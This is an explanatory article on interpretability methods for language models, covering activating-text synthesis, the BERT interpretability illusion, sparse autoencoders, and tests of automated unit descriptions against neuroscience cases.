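Language models take text instead of images, which changes how researchers look for a unit's preferred input. Most run a large collection of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly each activates the unit, and read the top ten or twenty. People have inspected single units of language networks for about a decade. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from 2015 and 2016 that found units tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length.

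### Why text resists gradient ascent

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers. A program can't make the token "dog" slightly more like "cat" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. It can run gradient ascent on the embeddings instead, but the result may not correspond to any token.

Suppose that each embedding is a single number and that three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 3. A unit's responses to these tokens are 2, 1 and 5, but its response is highest at 0.4, where it reaches 10. Ascent from 0 ends at 0.4, where there is no token. Rounding to the nearest token leads back to 0, with a response of 2, and the ascent never reaches the best token, at 3. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt on the language model BERT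 had this problem, although related methods had moderate success on smaller networks.

Another reason to rank passages is that it takes less computing time than synthesizing text. One pass through a collection yields the top passages for every unit, but a program has to synthesize text for each unit separately. Thompson and colleagues' method takes about 200 seconds per search on one graphics processor, so a million units would take more than six years.

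### Synthesizing text

Thompson and colleagues adapted a method for finding prompts that make a model misbehave. For a passage t, their program maximizes

L(t) = r(t) − λH(t),

where r(t) is the unit's response. H(t) is the passage's *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives a token after reading the ones before it. A high cross-entropy means that the text is unpredictable. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, average 3.7, which is like guessing each token from about 40 equally likely ones.

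The best value of λ differs between units, so the program uses eight values at once.

1. It starts with random passages of 12 tokens.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement of a token would raise L, and lists the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each passage, each with one token replaced from these lists, and runs them all through the model.
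4. For each λ, it keeps the variant with the highest L, then returns to step 2.

The program has to run the variants because the gradient only roughly predicts how the unit will respond to them. If the slope at 0 in the example is 10, the gradient predicts that moving to the token at 1 will raise the response by 10, but the response actually falls by 1. After 300 rounds, the researcher has a range of passages, from readable ones that activate the unit moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly.

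The most informative case was a neuron in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Passages synthesized to activate it contained "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Some combined several of these phrases in ways people rarely write, which suggests the neuron adds up evidence from separate checks. At an ordinary cross-entropy of 4, synthesized passages produced an activation 1 to 1.5 higher than the most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

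But the searches were unreliable. Across 60 random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single search could easily have missed the text that activates the neuron most. Nearly all the passages that activated the neuron above about 5 concerned examples, but many other kinds of text activated it up to that level. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the synthesized text produced a higher activation than the best natural passage but had no clear theme. Thompson and colleagues also tried random directions in the model's activations. When they accepted only reasonably predictable text, passages from the Pile produced slightly higher activations than synthesized ones.

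### The interpretability illusion

Natural passages can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ranked 624,712 sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated units in BERT's last layer. Each unit was one of the 768 numbers BERT uses to summarize a sentence. The top sentences for unit 221 seemed to share a clear theme within each collection, but the theme differed from one collection to the next.

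| Collection | Top sentences for unit 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about what a particular song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would probably have called it a song unit. To find out how common this is, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, some the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted sum of the 768 units), and some sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

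Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for units (80%) and 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%), compared with 4 of 29 random sets (14%). For both units and random directions, an average of about seven of the ten sentences fitted the pattern. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that training gave a unit a special role, since random directions produce such lists about as often.

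Most of this follows from searching many sentences and keeping the most extreme ones. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences in a collection cluster by topic. Suppose a collection has 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each. Along a random direction, suppose the topics' average responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sentences vary around their topic's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest topic average will be about 2.5 and the second highest about 2.1. The tenth-highest sentence from the first topic will score about 3.2, and the highest from the second about 3.1. The top ten sentences will therefore usually come mostly or entirely from one topic. This can happen along any direction, because some topic always lies furthest along it.

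A second collection covers other topics, so a different topic appears in a unit's top sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from. They also found that the top sentences for units with an apparent pattern were closer together in BERT's activation space than those for other units.

A few unusual sentences also dominate the lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. These outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 10%. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

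BERT's units still carry some consistent information. The team sorted each collection by a unit's activation, split it into five equal bands, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of unit-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce. The tokens most often involved were quotation marks and ordinary words such as "can", "is" and "she". These trends would be hard to find in a list of top sentences, because those sentences have many other things in common.

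### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, as overlapping directions that don't line up with its neurons, neurons are the wrong units to describe. Researchers have therefore tried to find the directions with *sparse autoencoders*. The approach comes from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied an autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They took the activations x from the *residual stream* halfway through the model. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. The autoencoder processes x in two steps.

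First, an encoder computes the activation of each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. Then a decoder tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where c is another constant. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to minimize the average over many tokens of

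‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so that only a few are active at once. It includes the length of dᵢ because halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ would otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The earlier example with colours shows why this can recover features that neurons mix. Two units stored red as (1, 0), green as (−0.5, 0.87) and blue as (−0.5, −0.87). One autoencoder could have a feature for each colour's direction. Another could have four features along the units' own axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both can rebuild each colour exactly. The first needs one feature with an activation of 1 for any colour, so its penalty is always λ. The second also has a penalty of λ for red, but green and blue each need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which give a penalty of 1.37λ. If one colour appears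 at a time and all three are equally common, the second's average penalty is about 1.25λ, so training favours the colour features.

The sparsity penalty also shrinks the activations. For a single feature with a true value of 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss at activation f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

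### One feature beyond its top passages

The passages that most strongly activated one feature in the largest autoencoder all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues didn't consider this sufficient, so they also set out to show that the text is about the bridge whenever the feature is active (*specificity*), and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

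To study specificity, they plotted the distribution of the feature's activations above zero, with examples of inputs that activate it weakly and strongly. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text at many tokens matched the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The feature also activated on relevant images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

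The weak activations matter because they can outnumber the strong ones. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages. The 50 strongest all mention the bridge, but only 95 of the other 950 do. The feature's label would fit all of the top 20 passages but only 14.5% of all 1,000. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B responded in this mixed way at lower activations.

A label also implies that the feature is usually active when the thing it names is mentioned, and specificity ratings don't measure this. A feature that was active for one in ten mentions of the bridge, and for nothing else, would get a perfect rating.

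To test a feature's influence, researchers *steer* the model by setting the feature to a chosen value while the model runs, which adds more or less of the direction dᵢ to the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues report that steering changed Claude's behaviour in ways consistent with their interpretations, including for features related to deception and bias. Unlike a list of passages, this is evidence that a feature's direction can affect the output. However, as with AlKhamissi and colleagues' face units, artificially changing a feature doesn't show how much the model relies on it in normal use.

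Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show what a typical feature is like. Searching thousands of features for one that fits a concept also makes false discoveries more likely. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this problem by testing whether 512 very active features in a small model were linked to positive or negative ratings in film reviews. It compared each feature with an artificial decoy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the ratings. The test, meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%, selected 129 features. The remaining 75% aren't necessarily noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar calls them, because a real feature could have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. It might detect dates, for example.

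### Synthesized text for learned features

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later tested text synthesis on 205 of these features from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Thompson and colleagues' method produced text that activated a feature more than the best passages from a training collection in 95% of cases. The team also gave GPT-4o the best passages and an automatically written description of each feature, and asked it to write text that would strongly activate the feature. GPT-4o's text activated the feature more than the best passages did for only 17% of the features.

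Some of the differences revealed errors in the descriptions. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description suggested something else, which misled GPT-4o. Another feature's most activating natural passages mentioned recent celebrities, but synthesized text about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. A researcher with only the natural passages might have concluded that the feature was about current fame.

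Graham and colleagues accepted text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. Thompson and colleagues treated values below about 6 as normal for short passages, so some of the text that Graham and colleagues selected may have been rather odd.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why the searches so often get stuck. They tried many replacement tokens partway through searches on features of Gemma 2 2B and recorded which ones raised the activation. Tokens that the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to raise it than lower-ranked ones, although the largest gains tended to come from near the top of the ranking. Searches from the same starting text also ended at different activations, typically separated by a fifth of the feature's highest activation in natural text.

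Their own method first builds passages from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the ones that activate the feature most. It then improves several groups of passages separately, so that they don't all become versions of the same text. Across 486 features, it reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method 79% of the time. Each search took only about 80 seconds, and the older method might have done better with more time.

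Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether the text has to be fluent. Adding a fluency penalty to a simpler method made it harder to reach high activations, and three raters who judged passages for 60 features found the results no easier to interpret. They rated ADAPT's passages significantly higher than the simpler method's. However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top natural passages, so they could judge whether the synthesized text showed a known pattern, but not whether they would have discovered it from that text alone.

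### What a feature does to the output

A list of inputs, natural or synthesized, shows what activates a feature but not how the model uses the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes features from the model's weights, without any text. A feature's encoder weights determine what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder direction determines what it adds. The model chooses its next token by comparing the final residual stream with a direction for each token in its vocabulary, so the paper compares the decoder direction with those same token directions.

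For instance, if a feature's direction is (1, 0) and the tokens "ice" and "fire" have the directions (2, 0) and (−1, 1), each unit of activation raises the score of "ice" by 2 and lowers that of "fire" by 1. One real feature in Gemma 2 9B raised the scores of "freezer", "chilled", "frozen" and similar words. Similarly, comparing the encoder weights with the token embeddings shows which input tokens activate the feature.

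In the Gemma models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, while those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens. The top passages for a late feature may therefore show text that comes before the word the feature predicts, and a reader could mistake that text for the feature's meaning.

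Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation. They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the score of its main token changed, then did the same with a feature that adds a vector of similar length but has no coherent group of tokens. The predicted feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change for predicted features was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is strong evidence that the weights reveal a real effect. But they ran each test on the passage that activates the feature most, so the results don't show how much the feature matters when it is only weakly active.

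The method also reveals little about features that don't promote particular tokens. Some of these may direct *attention*, the process that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Liu and Deng note that a feature can precisely direct attention without matching any recognizable token.

### Do the same features recur?

A feature could have clear top passages and a measurable effect, yet exist only because of how one autoencoder happened to train. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features.

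To test whether more data helps, Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. A feature counted as a match if its encoder weights and decoder direction were both closely similar to those of a single reference feature. For one autoencoder design trained on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after training on 50 million. Yet even the smallest data set gave reconstructions only modestly worse than the reference, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using mostly different features.

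They also proved that autoencoders trained on less data will end up with the same features as the reference if both have enough data, but only when there is a single best set of features, and there may well not be one. Suppose one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the same plane, but a strict test would probably find no match. Suppose also that passage A has activations (1, 0), passage B has activations (0.7, 0.9), and a feature's response is the dot product of a passage's activations with the feature's direction. The first feature in the first autoencoder responds to A with 1 and to B with 0.7, so it prefers A. Its closest counterpart in the second responds to A with 0.8 and to B with 1.1, so it prefers B. A researcher would describe the two features differently, even though the language model is the same.

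Defenders can reply that this is an ambiguity about axes rather than a sign that the features are noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies that support this reply. Lan and colleagues found that features span similar spaces across autoencoders, and even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. If so, the features that contribute most may also be the most stable. But a researcher can't tell from one autoencoder which features are stable, and the top passages for unstable features partly reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

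Another defence is practical. Shi and colleagues conclude that features from sparse autoencoders and similar methods have been useful in particular settings for tasks such as monitoring a model for a concept or editing what it does. They also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The two results are compatible, since a direction that reliably responds to text about bridges can be used to detect such text whether or not the model uses that direction for anything.

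## How can a description of a unit be tested?

The inputs that activate a unit most suggest a description of it, such as "mentions of dogs". The description is useful only if it also predicts the unit's responses to inputs that its writer did not see. In the tests with photographs, people predicted responses directly from pictures, without a written description. Language models have far too many features for people to study this way, so researchers have one model write the descriptions and another score them.

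*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, sorts the ways of evaluating descriptions into five families. One, semantic similarity, compares a description with another text. Two descriptions can agree and both be wrong, so tests that involve the unit itself are more informative. A tester can predict the unit's activations, sort inputs into activating and non-activating ones, generate new inputs from the description, or change the unit and observe the effect.

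### Precision and recall

Suppose a unit in a language model is active in 200 of 10,000 passages. Of these 200, 100 mention dogs and 100 mention wolves. The dog passages activate the unit more strongly, so the top 20 all mention dogs, and a researcher describes the unit as "dogs". Another 25 passages mention dogs but don't activate the unit.

*Precision* is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit, here 100/125 = 0.8. *Recall* is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, here 100/200 = 0.5. So the description fits every top passage but misses half of the inputs that activate the unit. The *F1 score* combines the two measures:

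F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62.

A broader description isn't necessarily better. If 500 passages mention animals, including all those that mention dogs or wolves, "animals" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.4, so its F1 score is 0.57. "Dogs and wolves" would score 0.94 if every mention of a wolf activates the unit. But someone would have to look at passages that activate the unit less strongly to find out that it responds to wolves.

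### Predicting activations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the writing and the scoring of descriptions for the 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model.

1. GPT-4 reads passages along with a neuron's activations and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token. This step is called *simulation*.
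3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation does not depend on scale. If the predictions for four tokens are (0, 8, 0, 2) and the actual activations are (0, 4, 0, 1), the score is a perfect 1.

More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but according to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

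A high score was also weaker evidence than it looked. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random. In the example with dogs, wolves activate the unit in 1% of passages, so the chance that five random passages include one of these is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Leaving wolves out of the description would therefore usually not affect the score. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" could have a precision as low as 0.5, but its score will be perfect unless the sample contains "2001".

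*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested how well 17 scoring methods separate right descriptions from wrong ones. In two sizes of GPT-2, ordinary correlation came first, scoring above 0.99 out of 1. Correlation on top-and-random passages came 15th, scoring 0.67 and 0.77. The second method is therefore weak mainly because of the choice of passages, not because it uses correlation.

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a test sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Randomly paired neurons and descriptions had an F1 of zero, so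 the descriptions did contain information about their neurons. But a neuron described as "days of the week", for example, didn't respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence and responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which made the test strict in one respect. A description written to explain the strongest activations can lose recall because of faint ones that hardly matter. They also found a correlation of only −0.1 between GPT-4's scores and F1, but all 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

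Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It isn't clear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A tester has to decide what a description covers before looking at the activations, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit.

### Sorting active from inactive inputs

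Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less, in which the scoring model only answers yes or no. In *detection*, the model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the passage contains a token that activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

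One way to score the answers is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating passages. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the activating passages and 70% of the others scores 0.8, while one that always answers yes scores 0.5.

A scorer can sometimes do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features. In 91% of the site's 17-token activating passages, the strongest activation falls on the centre token. A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

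The site hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code. The centre rule's score depends partly on this reconstruction. If the marks in non-activating passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be reliably better than the models. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on where they fell, and it scored 0.969.

Chen found a similar shortcut in the simulation scores from 2023. The data for each neuron list the five top-activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the rule looks somewhat better than it should.

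The scoring models may not have used these shortcuts. In the few fuzzing passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. But a score of 0.84 can't count as evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen proposes reporting the best such rule's score beside the model's, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled among features. The descriptions clearly helped a scoring model called Jev on ordinary text cut at random points, where it reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

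The test setup can also affect comparisons between autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring procedure dominate the variation in scores.

### Networks with random weights

Even a fair score shows only that a description fits a feature. Researchers often also want to conclude that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by describing features in networks that had learned little or nothing.

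They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. For each version and layer studied, they trained a sparse autoencoder on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions and 32 features active per token. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and was also the scorer in the fuzzing test. Results were measured by *AUROC*, the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

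| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing scores in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance |
| Randomized except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Overlap with the trained version |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Overlap with the trained version |
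| Untrained | Original starting values | Original starting values | Overlap with the trained version |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Learned | Near chance |

The overlap makes sense because random layers turn a word into a fairly consistent pattern of activity, as long as the word always has the same embedding. An autoencoder can devote a feature to that pattern. If the word is "river", then "the word 'river'" is a correct description of the feature, and its high score is justified. But the feature exists only because the word occurs in the text, and the network has learned nothing about rivers. In the control, a word has no consistent embedding, so no description in terms of words can fit.

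Another measure, *entropy*, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used it to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, though, because the control had the highest entropy.

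However, in the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of single-layer networks also found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found learned features. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In some versions the features' directions stayed at their random starting values, and in others they could barely move, as in the finding that Shi and colleagues cite. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing what the model knows. The team also generated artificial activations from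 3,200 features that they had chosen. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Human labels may provide a better standard. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) studied autoencoders for an image network. It scored how consistent each feature's images were, and the average score was nearly the same for trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random activations. Matching features to concepts that annotators had labelled in the images did distinguish them, but this method works only for concepts on the annotators' list.

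### Generating inputs from a description

Another way to test a description is to create new inputs that fit it and check whether they activate the unit. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) applied this test to regions of the human brain. A program wrote stories to fit a short description of what activates a region, and volunteers listened to them during fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Stories written for "locations" produced strong responses in three areas that earlier work had linked to places.

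*Letting the neural code speak*, by Lad and colleagues, applied the idea to single neurons in macaques, using digital twins of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

1. For each neuron, the twin picked the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses out of 1.2 million. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it also picked the 15 with the lowest.
2. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described every photograph in detail. Working only from these captions, it then wrote a short description of what excites the neuron and, where relevant, what suppresses it.
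3. Gemini turned the description into several prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, drew them.
4. A program shifted, rotated and resized each image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.

A description passed if the neuron's best image produced a response beyond a set percentile of the responses to photographs. The team also shifted, rotated and resized random photographs.

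| Area and description | Threshold | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% of neurons | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

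The V1 descriptions mentioned oriented edges, coarse or fine detail, and contrast. This is a useful check, because decades of physiology would predict these features and nobody had given the pipeline this information. The V4 descriptions combined shapes, colours and textures. One V4 neuron seemed to prefer a glossy, high-contrast, eye-like form.

The descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons did much worse. Many unrelated kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, and a single description can't cover them all. Words are also a poor way to specify the exact angle and width of stripes, and image generators may not draw them accurately even when the words are right. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

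The test is easier to pass than it sounds. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, so an image can pass without coming close to the 15 that the description summarizes. Choosing the best of several images also raises the chance of passing. A random photograph has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, while the best of ten has a 40% chance. The 8.8% figure is too low for each random photograph to have been the best of ten, so part of the gap probably comes from choosing the best image. But this can't explain most of the gap, because even the best of ten random photographs would exceed the 99th percentile for only about 10% of neurons, far below 84.4%.

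The test also doesn't measure recall. If someone tested the "dogs" description by generating passages about dogs, most would activate the unit, but none would mention a wolf, so the test wouldn't show whether the unit also responds to wolves. One success doesn't establish precision either. If only a fifth of the images that fit a description excited a neuron, a test that generated ten of them and kept the best would still succeed about 89% of the time.

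All the responses in the table are predictions from digital twins, and no monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues add that the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin. The models' outputs might therefore be consistent with one another because they reflect features common in ImageNet, even if they are wrong about the neuron. This is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the random photographs used for comparison also came from ImageNet. Images generated from another neuron's description would be a stricter control, because they would show whether a description is specific to its neuron.

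### Checking a brain model against known selectivity

Sometimes researchers can use a well-established description to test a model whose accuracy is in doubt. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points across the human cortex. Researchers usually judge such models by how well they predict new scans. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) instead tested whether the model's preferred images for seven regions match what neuroscientists already know about those regions.

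They ran gradient ascent on a grey image to maximize the predicted response of a region minus the average response of the rest of the cortex. Without the subtraction, the images tended to activate many regions at once. They didn't use an image generator, so a generator couldn't have introduced any faces that appeared. They ran five searches for each region, each from a different starting point.

| Region | Known preference | What the images showed | Highest predicted response among the seven regions |
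|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense, small edges | V1 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much like V1 | V1 (0.158, against 0.138 in V2) |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger patterns | V4 (0.251, against 0.179 in V3) |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, colour | Larger, organized curves | V4 |
| MT | Motion | Streaks, like a blurred photograph | MT |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths | Fusiform face area |
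| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | Parahippocampal place area |

The match is good for V1, MT and the face area. The streaks for MT are notable because the search could produce only still images. But the images for V2 and V3 each activated another region more strongly than the target region. The lines for the place area don't look like a scene, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them as one. Because the images were grey, they also couldn't reveal V4's preference for colour.

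The face result calls for some caution because Bladon and Bent judged the images by eye, knowing which region each one was for. In their main figure, they also replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had ever produced. The result would be more convincing if people who didn't know the targets could match the images to the regions. The best face image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times that of a photograph of a face, but they tried only one photograph. Nobody showed the images to people in a scanner, so the study checks TRIBE v2 but provides no new evidence about the cortex.

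### Changing the unit

The tests so far concern what activates a unit. A description like "years" may also lead readers to think that the network uses the unit to handle years. Huang and colleagues used an *interchange intervention* to test whether it does.

A model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter records a neuron's activation during the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer to the second prompt should change from 2024 to 2001. This prediction is more specific than one tested by ablation, where any change in the answer might seem to confirm the description.

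Huang and colleagues ran such tests for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, replacing between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect. Changing a single neuron did not alter the answer as predicted in any of the tasks.

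The descriptions could still be right about what activates the neurons. If hundreds of neurons encode the year together, changing one won't shift the answer, just as removing one of many similar units often does little damage. OpenAI had also warned that its method describes a neuron only in terms of its input. The description "responds to full stops" would fit both a neuron that signals that the next word needs a capital letter and one that helps count sentences.

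### Which conclusions does each test support?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. They place automated descriptions in the first group, because predicting a feature's activations on new text doesn't confirm that the feature has any effect. Hu and colleagues divide the path from observation to mechanism more finely, into a preliminary rule and five principles:

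- Rule 0: Ask how far a result depends on the way of measuring it.
- Rule 1: Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature or a whole population) as a hypothesis.
- Rule 2: Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
- Rule 3: Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Rule 4: Find out how the parts depend on one another.
- Rule 5: Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the choice of what to study.

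The tests can satisfy these rules only in part.

| Test | Rules it can help satisfy |
|---|---|
| Predicting activations, or sorting inputs | 0, with shuffled descriptions and random networks as controls; 1, if the tester compares single units with groups |
| Generating inputs | 0, if the tester tries other generators and twins and records real responses |
| Comparing a brain model with known selectivity | 0, as a check on the model |
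| Changing the unit | 2; also 3, if the description predicts the particular change |

Huang and colleagues' data illustrate a test of rule 1. They fitted a simple readout to predict from neurons' activations whether a text matched a description. The readout reached an F1 of 0.60 with the one neuron whose description fitted best, and 0.73 with 16 neurons. With randomly chosen neurons, it reached only 0.29 with one but 0.69 with 16. The information is evidently spread across the layer, so a single neuron may be the wrong thing to describe.

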